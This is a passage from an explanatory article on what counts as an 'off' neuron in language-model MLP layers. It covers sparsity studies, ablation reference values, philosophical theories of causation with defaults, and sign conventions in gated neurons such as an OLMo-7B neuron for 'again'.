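By this criterion, about 60% of the neurons in a SiLU model are off on a typical token. In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the criterion reduced the share of active neurons by 61% compared with the usual ReLU definition, which counts every nonzero output as active.

Luo and colleagues found that CETT gave a better trade-off between sparsity and performance than top-k or a fixed threshold. But they applied those two rules only to the gate output, whereas CETT used the whole contribution. Some of CETT's advantage may therefore come from including u and the output vector rather than from how it sets its thresholds.

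Researchers disagree about whether larger models have a larger share of inactive neurons. Luo and colleagues found little relation to size. Zhang and colleagues saw similar curves for SwiGLU versions of LLaMA-2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but sparsity grew with size in the versions they had converted to ReGLU. Szatkowski and colleagues report that the potential for sparsity grows with size across modern model families.

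### Mistral-7B and its ReLU version

Federici and colleagues made a more direct comparison between Mistral-7B and TurboSparse-Mistral, a version that other researchers had converted to ReLU and retrained. They removed the smallest activations on each token and measured what percentage they could remove before the MMLU score dropped by 1%. The limit was about 50% for the original model and more than 90% for the ReLU version.

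The gap between the two limits suggests that many of the smaller activations in the SwiGLU model together contribute to its performance, since the limits should be close if SwiGLU were just ReLU with harmless noise below zero. The gap doesn't show that the negative tail is the cause, because removing small activations also removes small positive ones, and the retraining changed the model's weights. The 50% limit might also be higher if the criterion included output vectors.

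Federici and colleagues also trained small networks to predict from a layer's input which activations would be smallest, so that the model could skip them. When they used these predictions to remove half of the activations, the MMLU score fell by almost 10% for Mistral-7B and hardly at all for the ReLU version. They suggest that predicting a zero in a ReLU model requires only the sign of a dot product. In a SwiGLU model, an activation can be small because u is near zero, because g is near zero, or because g is very negative, so the inputs that leave a neuron "off" don't all lie on one side of a simple boundary.

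### Prox and SGA-Sparse

More recent work gives higher figures. Liu and colleagues first tested an ideal case in which they knew every activation exactly before choosing which neurons to skip. For most of their ten models, skipping the 70% of neurons with the smallest activations raised perplexity by less than 3%. They attribute this to the distribution of activations, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. If the distribution were exactly Laplace, the largest 30% of activations would hold about 88% of the sum of squares. They add that this sum doesn't determine the layer's error, because each activation multiplies a different output vector.

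Prox itself must use estimates. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, without retraining. The percentages at the top are the savings in computation after subtracting the computation needed to make the estimates. The percentages in brackets are the target shares of neurons skipped.

| Model | All neurons | 40% (62%) | 50% (70%) | 60% (70%) | 70% (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
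| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.1 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 63.4 |

The share of skipped neurons is the same in the 50% and 60% columns, but the estimates are cruder in the 60% column. All five scores are lower there, so some of the loss comes from skipping the wrong neurons rather than too many. The losses in the last column range from 3.1 points for Qwen3-14B to 12.4 for Qwen3-4B, so no single percentage of neurons is safe to skip in every model.

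Yin and Li trained models to work with few neurons, rather than looking for neurons that a finished model can do without. They continued training all the weights of existing Llama models on about 30 billion tokens. For each token, they kept the neurons with the largest gate outputs and set all other activations to zero. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Original | 75% of neurons skipped | 85% skipped |
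|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.9 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.6 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7 | 66.0 | 65.0 |

The training-free methods tested at the same levels all lost more than 10 points. Some of these methods also remove parts of the layer's input, and CATS selects neurons using only the gate, so the losses don't cleanly measure how much the small activations matter.

The small losses after training may understate how much sparsity harms performance, because Yin and Li compared their sparse models with the originals, which had not received the same extra training. In the 1-billion-parameter model at 75% sparsity, accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 60.4 to 67.4, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from 63.6 to 59.0. Perplexity also rose by 23% to 31% across the six sparse models, although some of this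 increase may come from the change in training text.

Training also changed which neurons the models could do without. Before it, ranking by u beat ranking by the gate output by 9.8 points at 85% sparsity in the 3-billion-parameter model. After 10 billion tokens of training with each rule, ranking by the gate output was better by 1.5 points. Each trained model performed best near the sparsity it had trained with, and turning more neurons back on made it worse, so the skipped neurons were unnecessary because the model had adapted to their absence.

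These models have an exact off state, since a skipped neuron contributes zero and receives no gradient on that token. This state differs from ReLU's because the ranking ignores the sign of the gate output. The model may therefore keep a neuron with g = -1.28 (gate output -0.278) and skip one with g = 0.4 (gate output 0.239). Like the zeros in the Meta models trained with a mixture of SiLU and ReLU, these zeros are little evidence of what "off" means in an ordinary SwiGLU model.

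### How small contributions add up

Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B have 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. Suppose each neuron in a layer contributes a vector of length 0.01, which looks negligible. The length of their sum depends on the vectors' directions.

If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel. The squared length of the sum is on average the sum of the squared lengths, so the length is about 0.01 × √14,336, or 1.2. If all the vectors point the same way, their lengths add directly, and the sum has length 143. That is about 120 times as long, although each neuron's contribution has the same length in both cases.

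Real contributions probably lie between these extremes, and even slight alignment makes their sum much longer. If the average cosine between pairs of contributions is c, the length of the sum is 0.01 × √(14,336 × (1 + 14,335c)). With c = 0.01, pairs are on average almost at right angles, but the sum has length 14.4, twelve times the length for random directions.

Small contributions are more likely to add up in a plain GELU layer than in a SwiGLU layer. Each GELU neuron in the negative tail subtracts a little of its output vector, so if those vectors share a direction, the contributions add up along it. In a SwiGLU layer, the activations can have either sign, so the contributions of two neurons with similar output vectors may cancel. If the summed contribution is roughly the same on every token, replacing each activation with its average instead of zero would preserve most of it.

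CETT accounts for all of this, unlike a threshold on individual contributions, because it adds the vectors before measuring the length of the sum. Even the random sum of 1.2 may not be small enough to ignore. If a few additional neurons with large contributions brought the layer's output to a length of 6, dropping the 14,336 small ones would give a CETT of 0.2, the level at which Zhang and colleagues saw performance begin to fall.

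### Average loss and single outputs

Sparsity results support the claim that a model can do without a set of neurons with little loss in performance on average. That claim neither implies nor follows from the claim that a given neuron made no difference to a particular output.

One reason is that dropping a set of neurons can have a different effect from dropping its members individually. In the first version of the five-neuron layer, the contributions (0, 0.5) and (0, -0.5) cancel, so dropping both neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged, but dropping only one changes it. Conversely, in the accumulation example, dropping any one of the 14,336 neurons may be harmless, but dropping all of them is not.

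Averages over tokens can also hide large effects on individual tokens. A 1% rise in perplexity, the limit that Luo and colleagues allow, corresponds to a rise of about 0.01 in the average loss, which adds up to about 10 over 1,000 tokens. If the whole increase fell on one token, the model's probability for that token would drop by a factor of about 21,000. Real increases are surely more spread out, but the average doesn't measure how much.

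Benchmark averages can also hide changes on individual tests. In the smallest ReLU model that Luo and colleagues tested, skipping neurons up to the 1% limit raised the average reading score by 0.2 points. But accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 30.1 to 28.5, while the F1 score on TyDiQA, a question-answering test, rose from 17.9 to 19.9. When they allowed a 10% rise in perplexity, scores across all their models fell by an average of 0.45 points on commonsense tests and 3.64 on reading tests. They acknowledge that a model's measured sparsity can depend on the data.

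Sometimes two averages for the same model lead to different conclusions about whether skipped neurons were inactive. Liu and colleagues report that with Prox at its 40% setting, the benchmark score of Gemma-3-12B, which uses GEGLU, fell only from 77.9 to 77.6, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 36.0. The benchmarks suggest that the skipped neurons were inactive, but the model's worse predictions of ordinary text suggest that many of them were not.

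A threshold on the contribution limits a neuron's direct effect on the logits. Ignoring the final normalisation, the direct effect on a token's logit is the dot product of the neuron's contribution and the token's unembedding vector, so its size can't exceed the product of their lengths. If the contribution has a length of at most 0.05 and the token's vector has length 2, the neuron directly changes the logit by at most 0.1 in either direction. This limit doesn't cover indirect effects, because later layers may respond strongly to a small change.

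Whether a logit change of 0.1 matters depends on the output. Suppose that N, the suppressor from the earlier example, has an activation of -0.05, which raises X's logit by 0.1. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and X is ahead of another token, Y, by 0.08. Without N's contribution, Y would be ahead by 0.02 and the model would output Y instead. Yet if these are the only two plausible tokens, X's probability would fall only from 52% to 49.5%, which would barely change an average over many tokens.

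If X is ahead by 3 instead, N's contribution of 0.1 doesn't change which token wins. With an activation of 3, N would have lowered X's logit by 6, and Y would have won. So a researcher could reasonably say that the model produced X because N was off, even though N's activation was not exactly zero.

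## The view that off means a chosen reference value

On this view, a neuron is off when its activation is at or near a chosen reference value. The thresholds in the last section all measure how far an activation or contribution is from zero, but zero may not be a neuron's usual state. If a SwiGLU neuron has an activation of about -0.8 on almost every token, an activation of 0 is unusual. Some researchers therefore measure activity from another reference value, such as the neuron's average.

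If a neuron's reference value is r, its contribution to the residual stream at activation a differs from its contribution at r by (a - r) · w_out. When r = 0, this difference is the neuron's whole contribution.

The arithmetic of an MLP layer doesn't single out zero. For any fixed reference values r_i, the layer's output splits into two sums:

Σ a_i · w_i = Σ r_i · w_i + Σ (a_i - r_i) · w_i

The first sum on the right is the same vector for every token, so it acts as a constant bias. A researcher could subtract r_i from each activation and add that vector to the layer's output without changing the model's behaviour. A neuron with an activation of -0.8, equal to its reference value, would then have an activation of 0, so anyone who equates "off" with zero would have to say that this change turned the neuron off.

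### Default and deviant states

Philosophers of causation often test their theories on "neuron diagrams", which are drawings of units that switch each other on and off. These diagrams aren't meant to model brains or AI systems. Beckers and Vennekens (2014) explain in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* that each unit has a default "off" state and a deviant "on" state, in which it fires.

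One of their diagrams has five units. D fires if C fires, B fires if A fires and C doesn't, and E fires if B or D fires. Suppose that A and C both fire. Then D and E fire too, while C keeps B silent. It seems clear that C caused E to fire, but if C had stayed silent, B would have fired and set off E anyway. A theory that counts C as a cause only if E wouldn't have fired without it therefore gives the wrong answer.

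The philosopher Ned Hall solves this by returning some units to their defaults. If C and E still fire in the simplified situation, and E would not fire there without C, then C is a cause of E. Returning A to "off" is enough here, because E then depends on C alone. This procedure requires a default for every unit. The diagrams specify one, but a GELU neuron has no specified default, so "return A to off" could mean setting its activation to zero, to its average or to something else.

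Beckers and Vennekens point out that the diagrams can't directly express the claim that the absence of C caused E. Hall responded by arguing that absences are not causes.

### Why the formal theories need defaults

Many philosophers and computer scientists use structural equations instead of diagrams. Each variable gets an equation that sets its value from the values of other variables, much like an assignment in a computer program. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, apply the method to a version of the houseplant that nobody watered. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot weather, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D = 1 if they die. The equation is

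D = H × (1 - W)

In the story, H = 1 and W = 0, so D = 1. Changing either H to 0 or W to 1 would have saved the flowers. The heat and the neighbour's failure to act have the same standing in the equation, because 0 is just another value that W can take.

Two stories can share an equation but call for different verdicts about causation. If lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur, people readily call both causes. Suppose instead that an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the fire's. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. A definition of causation that uses only the equations must treat the two stories alike. Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations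 and Causation*, considers the lack of a distinction between default states and deviations from them the most philosophically interesting problem for the standard versions of this approach.

Later theories include the distinction between default and deviant values. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, a causal model lists which values are which. *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow, 2023) uses the same distinction in the rules it proposes for following a cause to its effects.

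Defaults also help with the large number of absences that could count as causes, the subject of Lavelle, Botterill and Lock's *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses a hospital with 100 doctors. One of them is assigned to a patient, Billy, and forgets to treat him, so he is still ill the next day. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, but it would be strange to list their failures to do so as 99 more causes of his illness.

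Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Almost any of the 14,336 gated neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B could have stopped the model from producing X if its activation had been large enough in the right direction. Unless something narrows down the candidates, the absence of thousands of such activations in every layer counts as a cause of X.

### Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering

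Halpern and Hitchcock start from a standard definition of causation based on structural equations and add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are. A world is an assignment of values to all the variables in the model. To show that something was a cause, one has to find a world, called the witness, in which the candidate cause has a different value and the effect doesn't happen. Halpern and Hitchcock accept a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world.

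In the hospital case, the assigned doctor's failure to treat Billy is a cause because the world in which he treats Billy is more normal than the actual one. The other 99 doctors' failures are not causes, since the worlds in which one of them steps in are less normal.

The ordering can also leave two worlds unranked, as it does in the bodyguard example. The actual world contains an antidote but no poison, and the witness contains poison but no antidote. The presence of either is unusual. Neither world is more normal than the other, nor are they equally normal, so the witness doesn't count and the antidote isn't a cause.

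The account also makes causation a matter of degree. If several causes have witnesses that count, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause. Philosophers disagree about omissions even when they agree on all the facts, and Halpern and Hitchcock can represent four of their positions as different orderings of three worlds. One is the actual world. In the "cool" world, the weather is cool, nobody waters the flowers, and they live. In the "watered" world, the weather is hot, but the neighbour waters the flowers and they live.

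| Position on omissions | Ordering of the worlds | Is the neighbour's failure a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Cool is more normal than actual, and actual is more normal than watered | No |
| Causes like any other | Cool and watered are about equally normal, and neither is less normal than actual | Yes, about as much as the heat |
| Causes of a secondary kind | Cool is more normal than watered, and watered is at least as normal as actual | Yes, but less than the heat |
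| Causes if they break a norm | Watered is at least as normal as actual only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers | Only in that case |

Halpern and Hitchcock attribute to Beebee and Moore the view that omissions are never causes. Lewis and Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes, so if one neighbour's failure to water the flowers caused them to die, every other neighbour's failure did too. Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status, and McGrath holds that whether an omission is a cause depends on norms.

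In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Fischer doubts that this is what divides the philosophers. Moore objects to omissions on metaphysical grounds, and he is unlikely to agree that absences are always more normal than positive events, since living people, for example, breathe more often than they don't.

Deciding what counts as an absence is also a problem. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. Holding her breath is an action, but it is also just not breathing, so it is unclear whether her survival is a case of causation by omission.

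The same ambiguity arises with a GELU neuron at z = -5. Its output is almost zero, but unless the neuron has a large negative bias, z is that low only because something earlier in the network has made the input point strongly against the neuron's input weights. At z = 0, a neuron without a bias also outputs zero, but only because the input has no component along its weights. Someone who looks only at the output would call both neurons off, even though only the first is being suppressed.

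### Which tokens set the norm

To apply the normality ordering to a neuron, a researcher has to decide what is normal for it. Halpern and Hitchcock list several kinds of norm, including moral rules, institutional policies, and standards of proper functioning for things like hearts and spark plugs. The easiest kind to apply to a neuron is statistical, but what happens most often depends on which tokens the researcher counts.

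Suppose that N, the neuron that lowers X's logit by 2 per unit of activation, has an activation of 3 on French text and 0 on everything else, and that 5% of tokens are French. Suppose also that on an English token, N is at 0 and the model outputs X, but it would not have output X if N had been at 3. The witness for "the model produced X because N was off" is then a world in which a French neuron fires on English text. That world is less normal than the actual one, so N's inactivity isn't a cause.

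If N is at 0 on a French token instead, its inactivity does count as evidence, because N normally fires there and 0 is a deviation. This seems a reasonable way to deal with the thousands of inactive neurons in each layer. It keeps the ones that would usually have fired in this context and drops the ones that nobody would have expected to fire.

An average over all tokens would obscure this distinction. N's overall average is 0.15, so an activation of 0 is only 0.15 below that reference value, a difference of 0.3 in X's logit. N's average on French text is 3, so an activation of 0 is 3 below that reference value, a difference of 6 in the logit. A researcher who writes "compared with the neuron's average" must therefore say which text the average comes from.

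### Contrastive causation

Another approach puts the reference value into the causal claim itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, one proposal, based on Hitchcock's work in the 1990s, is that causal claims have the form "c rather than c* causes e". Schaffer's *Contrastive causation* (2005) defended a version with a contrast on both sides, "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*".

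For a neuron, c is its actual activation and c* is the reference value. In the earlier case where X leads its rival Y by 3, suppose that N is at 0. Counting only the direct path, the contrast determines whether N's activation explains the output:

- At 3, N would have lowered X's logit enough for Y to win. N's being at 0 rather than 3 caused the model to output X rather than Y.
- At -0.8, N would have raised X's logit by 1.6, and X would have won by more. N's being at 0 rather than -0.8 did not cause the model to output X rather than Y.

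The phrase "because N was off" omits both contrasts. People usually fill them in without noticing, and in most cases they probably imagine N firing strongly. But the standard ways of ablating a neuron often use a different contrast.

### Four values for ablation

When researchers ablate a neuron, they replace its activation with a reference value and see what changes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compare four choices:

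- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset.
- **Resampling** uses the neuron's activation on a different input.
- **Peak ablation**, which they introduce, uses the neuron's most common activation. They sort its activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one.

Suppose N is a gated neuron whose activation is -1 on 80% of tokens and 0 on the other 20%. Its average activation is then -0.8, and the peak of its distribution is at -1. A plain GELU or SiLU neuron never goes this low. On the current token, N's activation is 0. The table shows what each method would find, again counting only the direct path.

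| Method | Replacement value | Change in activation | Change in X's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | -0.8 | -0.8 | +1.6 |
| Peak ablation | -1 | -1 | +2 |
| Resampling | -1 on 80% of draws, 0 on the rest | -0.8 on average | +1.6 on average |

Zero ablation changes nothing, so a researcher who uses it would conclude that N was off and had no effect. Mean ablation uses N's average as the reference value, and N is 0.8 away from it here. N usually promotes X but doesn't in this case, so X's logit is 1.6 lower than it would be with N at its average.

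On a token where N's value is -1, the results are reversed. Zero ablation lowers X's logit by 2, and peak ablation leaves it unchanged. Mean ablation still has a small effect, because it sets N to -0.8, a value N never takes.

None of these methods would show that N could have prevented X by firing at 3. To test that, a researcher would have to take the replacement value from a prompt on which N fires.

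### The study of peak ablation

Pochinkov and colleagues propose that a neuron has a baseline activation, typically zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and departs from the baseline in response to particular features. If so, ablating the neuron by fixing its activation at a constant removes the information it was providing, and can push the residual stream into a state the rest of the model doesn't normally receive. The information is lost whichever constant the researcher chooses, but the disruption to the residual stream should be smallest when the constant is the baseline.

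They tested this on two models that generate text (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa Large) and one that classifies images (ViT Base). They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, and repeated this with three random selections. At each step they measured how often the model's top prediction was correct, using 100,000 tokens of text or 1,000 images. The table gives the accuracy in percent with half the neurons ablated. For the text models they tried three sources of resampled values (random characters, random tokens and generated text), so the last column gives a range.

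| Model | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in all three text models, but its lead was small, and was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Mistral. With 90% of the neurons ablated, zero ablation was the best of the three constants for RoBERTa (11.2, compared with 6.4 for peak). Resampling was far worse than the constants at 50%, probably because activations from random text give the later layers information about the wrong input. Other researchers have studied specific tasks by resampling from carefully matched prompts, and this result doesn't count against that method.

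These results are all for neurons in attention layers, not MLP neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues avoided MLP neurons because their activation functions favour positive values, which makes the analysis harder. Most of the attention neurons had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero. For such a neuron, zero, the mean and the peak are nearly the same number, so it isn't surprising that the three methods gave similar results.

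For MLP neurons, zero, the average activation and the most common activation can be much further apart. If a plain GELU neuron's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, its average activation is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. Its most common activation is about -0.17, GELU's minimum, because the curve is flat there and maps a wide range of inputs to almost the same output.

If N is such a neuron and its activation is 0, even the direction of its measured effect depends on the ablation method. Mean ablation lowers X's logit by 0.56, which suggests that N's activation was favouring X, but peak ablation raises the logit by 0.34, which suggests that N was suppressing X. Peak ablation would also treat the bottom of GELU's dip, the lowest value GELU can output, as this neuron's off state, whereas a ReLU neuron is off at 0.

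Comparing how much damage each reference value does to the model is a sensible test for someone who wants to remove many neurons while keeping the model working. It doesn't settle which value is right, because the best method varied with the model and with the share of neurons removed. A value that works well for half of a model's neurons at once also needn't be the right comparison for one neuron on one token.

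### Does the explanation depend on the analyst?

If the researcher chooses the reference value, the researcher also seems to decide what caused the output. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves note that a modeller who can freely choose the normality ordering can make any claim of causation false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise theory (quoted in Fischer).

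Blanchard and Schaffer also deny that ordinary causal judgments show a need for defaults. In a well-known experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, which leaves her without one when she needs it. Only administrative assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from -3 to 3, people gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and -1.2 to the same claim about the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both. Halpern and Hitchcock take such results as evidence that norms are part of how people understand causation. Blanchard and Schaffer think the results reflect a bias, and that the concept of causation itself has nothing to do with norms. We can't tell from the ratings alone which reading is right.

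Blanchard and Schaffer would rather fix the model than add defaults to it. Their example is a garden in which the flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Nobody takes the second possibility seriously, so they leave the Queen out of the model, and only the gardener's failure remains as a cause. Fischer replies that judgments about which possibilities are serious rest on much the same ideas of what is normal as defaults do. Someone who believed that watering was the Queen's job would leave out the gardener instead, and this odd belief would distort the whole model. Fischer would rather keep such judgments in the defaults, where other people can see and dispute them. But he accepts Blanchard and Schaffer's criticism of using defaults to separate cases like the fire and the antidote.

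For neurons, a rule against far-fetched possibilities might allow only activations that the neuron takes. This would exclude -0.8 for the neuron that is always at -1 or 0, but it would not determine which of those two values is the default.

The default could also come from the system's undisturbed behaviour, an idea that Halpern and Hitchcock mention. In Newtonian mechanics, for example, a body keeps moving at a constant velocity unless a force acts on it. An MLP neuron has no obvious equivalent, because the model computes its activation afresh for each token and it has no resting state to return to. A neuron without biases would output zero if its input were zero, but this practically never happens because the model normalises the input first.

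Halpern and Hitchcock's main reply is that once someone has chosen the variables, it is an objective fact which equations correctly describe what would happen under each intervention. Normality comes in only when people go on to single out particular events as causes. This reply works unusually well for neural networks, because a researcher can set N to any value, run the rest of the model and record the result. Two researchers who use 0 and -0.8 as their reference values will agree on what the model would output in both cases and disagree only about which of those outputs to compare with the actual one.

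People who hold this view can also give reasons for their choice of reference value. Zero is the natural choice for testing whether the model could do without N on this token. The average is better for measuring what N's response to this token added to its usual output, and a value from a second prompt is better for explaining why the model answered the two prompts differently. A researcher who tries several reference values and reports only the one that gives the expected result has no such reason for the choice. For the GELU neuron at 0, choosing the reference this way would be enough to change the conclusion from N suppressing X to N promoting it.

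## The view that gated neurons have signed contributions and no off state

Gerstner and Schütze describe a SwiGLU or GEGLU neuron as having four states, one for each combination of the signs of the gate value g and the up value u. Depending on these signs, the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream on some tokens and subtracts it on others. None of the four is an off state, whereas the views so far all sort a neuron's values into "on" and "off".

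### The four sign combinations

| Gate value g | Up value u | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, with no upper limit | Adds the output vector |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, with no lower limit | Subtracts the output vector |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, at most 28% of u in size | Subtracts a smaller amount |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, at most 28% of u in size | Adds a smaller amount |

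The 28% limit applies to a SiLU gate. For a GELU gate it is 17%.

Gerstner and Schütze give an example of the last two rows. Suppose a neuron's up weights and output vector both point towards the token "review", while its gate weights respond to signs that the next word is a verb. If a verb is likely, g might be 2. When the residual stream already points towards "review", with u = 3, the activation is 5.3 and the neuron adds more "review". When it points away, with u = -3, the activation is -5.3 and the neuron pushes it further away, so in both cases the neuron amplifies the component that is already there.

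If a verb is somewhat unlikely and g = -1, SiLU(g) is about -0.27, so u = 3 gives an activation of -0.81. The neuron then subtracts a little "review" from a residual stream that points towards it. With u = -3, it adds a little to one that points away. In both cases, the neuron weakly dampens the "review" component that it would amplify if g were positive. With a ReLU gate, it would leave the residual stream unchanged.

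### Why positive and negative are partly conventions

Write w_gate and w_up for a gated neuron's two sets of input weights. Its contribution is

SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x) × w_out

If we flip the signs of both w_up and w_out, the two minus signs cancel, so the neuron's contribution is the same for every input x. Its activation, however, changes sign on every token. The first two rows of the table swap places, and so do the last two.

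Whether a gated neuron "activates positively" on a text therefore depends partly on how its weights are stored. Each of the 11,008 neurons in an OLMo-7B layer has two equivalent versions, and training could as easily have produced either one. The neuron's contribution is the same in both versions, for example a push towards "review" on this token.

The gate lacks this symmetry because SiLU(-g) equals SiLU(g) - g, so flipping the gate weights changes the size of the output as well as its sign. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, while SiLU(-2) is -0.24. Plain GELU and SiLU neurons lack the symmetry for the same reason. A researcher can therefore interpret the sign of g, but the sign of u means little without the direction of the output vector.

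### The neuron for "again"

Gerstner and Schütze's main example is neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B-0424, which is neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer, with both numbered from zero. Its output vector lies close to the unembedding vectors of "again" and a few similar tokens, so a positive activation raises the logit of "again". Both sets of input weights point roughly the opposite way, in a direction they call "minus again".

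It isn't clear from the weights alone whether the neuron should respond when "again" is a plausible next token or an implausible one. But the gate and up weights are similar (cosine 0.72), so Gerstner and Schütze expected g and u usually to have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. If the layer's inputs pointed in random directions, the signs would match on about 75% of tokens.

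They then ran the model on about 20 million tokens and found something quite different.

| Gate value | Up value | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Effect on "again" | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Under 15% | 3.48 | Raises it | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | -5.12 | Lowers it | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
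| Negative | Positive | Under 15% | Not given | Lowers it | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | Raises it | "Again" is often the next word, or at least a plausible one |

The two combinations without a pattern make up the remaining 15% of tokens, so g and u had the same sign on at most 32% of tokens. The signs may differ this often because the inputs to a layer don't point in random directions. If most tokens share a component that raises g and lowers u, the signs will usually differ even though the two weight vectors are similar.

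When g and u are both positive, the neuron activates most strongly on "door" followed by "often", and next most strongly on the end of "volcanoes" followed by "body". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the residual stream sometimes ends up near "minus again" for reasons unrelated to the word "again". A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and the neuron may be correcting for this. When g is positive and u is negative, they think the neuron may keep "again" from competing with similar adverbs.

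The last row is the most relevant to what "off" means. These activations often occur on the word "once", as in "once again". The model already ranks "again" highly there, so the residual stream has a small component in the direction of "again", and both g and u are negative because their weights point in the opposite direction. The activation is therefore positive, and the neuron promotes "again" with its gate closed.

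In a simplified case, the gate and up weights are identical, and g = u = -t when the residual stream promotes "again" with strength t. The activation, which sets the size of the boost, is then t²σ(-t). It is 0.27 at t = 1, peaks at about 0.48 near t = 2.2, and falls to 0.17 at t = 5. The boost is therefore largest when "again" is a moderate candidate and small when it is already a strong one. With a ReLU gate, the boost would be zero at every t.

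In the real neuron the boost can be larger, because u can be much more negative than g. Given the 28% limit, an activation of 1.58 with a closed gate requires u to be about -5.7 or lower. That activation is nearly half the neuron's largest positive activation.

This neuron raised "again" on "once". A researcher who goes by the sign of the gate would say that it was off there and therefore failed to suppress "again". That is partly true, since the neuron's activation is negative on more than two thirds of tokens and lowers "again" on them, but it leaves out the increase on "once".

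### Two papers with opposite signs

Gerstner and Schütze described the same neuron in their 2025 paper, and most of the signs there are reversed.

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights | Minus again | Minus again |
| Up weights | Again | Minus again |
| Output vector | Minus again | Again |
| Most extreme activations | 5.12 and -3.48 | -5.12 and 3.48 |
| Up value on "once" | Positive | Negative |
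| Activation on "once" | Negative | Positive |
| Effect on "again" after "once" | Raises it | Raises it |

The two accounts describe the same behaviour. The 2026 paper preprocesses the weights before analysing them, and flipping the signs of the up weights and the output vector explains every difference in the table. The flip changes the cosine between the gate and up weights from -0.72 to 0.72 but leaves the cosine between the up weights and the output vector at -0.85. The gate value on "once" is negative in both papers.

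The 2025 paper also describes it as surprising that the neuron often activates positively, while the 2026 paper describes it as surprising that the neuron often activates negatively, but both are referring to the same 67.7% of tokens. A reader who missed the difference in sign convention could easily conclude that one of the papers was wrong.

### How GLUScope collects its examples

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope, an open-source tool and website, because earlier tools weren't designed for gated neurons. Neuroscope, the site that inspired it, shows the texts on which each neuron's activation is highest. For neuron 31.9634, that list would show tokens where both values are positive, with activations up to 3.48. A second list, of the most negative activations, would show the adverbs, with activations down to -5.12. The "once again" cases reach only 1.58, so Gerstner and Schütze argue that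 both lists would miss them.

The data come from running OLMo-7B-0424 on 45,734 texts from Dolma, the public training data of the OLMo models, with each text cut off at 1,024 tokens. The run took about five days on one GPU. For every neuron, a program counted how often each sign combination occurred. For each combination, it stored the average and the 16 most extreme values of four quantities (g, SiLU(g), u and the activation), along with the texts in which those extreme values occurred. Each text could appear only once in a list, so one repetitive document couldn't fill it.

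The website shows a few selected neurons, but users can make a page for any other neuron in about a minute without running the model again. The tool can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

Separating the combinations reduces the problem with top examples but doesn't remove it. Both values are negative on 17.34% of 20 million tokens, or about 3.5 million, and "again" can be a plausible next word after only a small fraction of those. The interpretation of this combination is based on its 16 strongest examples. On most of the other tokens, the neuron also raises "again" with its gate closed, presumably by a much smaller amount and for reasons unrelated to the word.

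### Closed gates across many neurons

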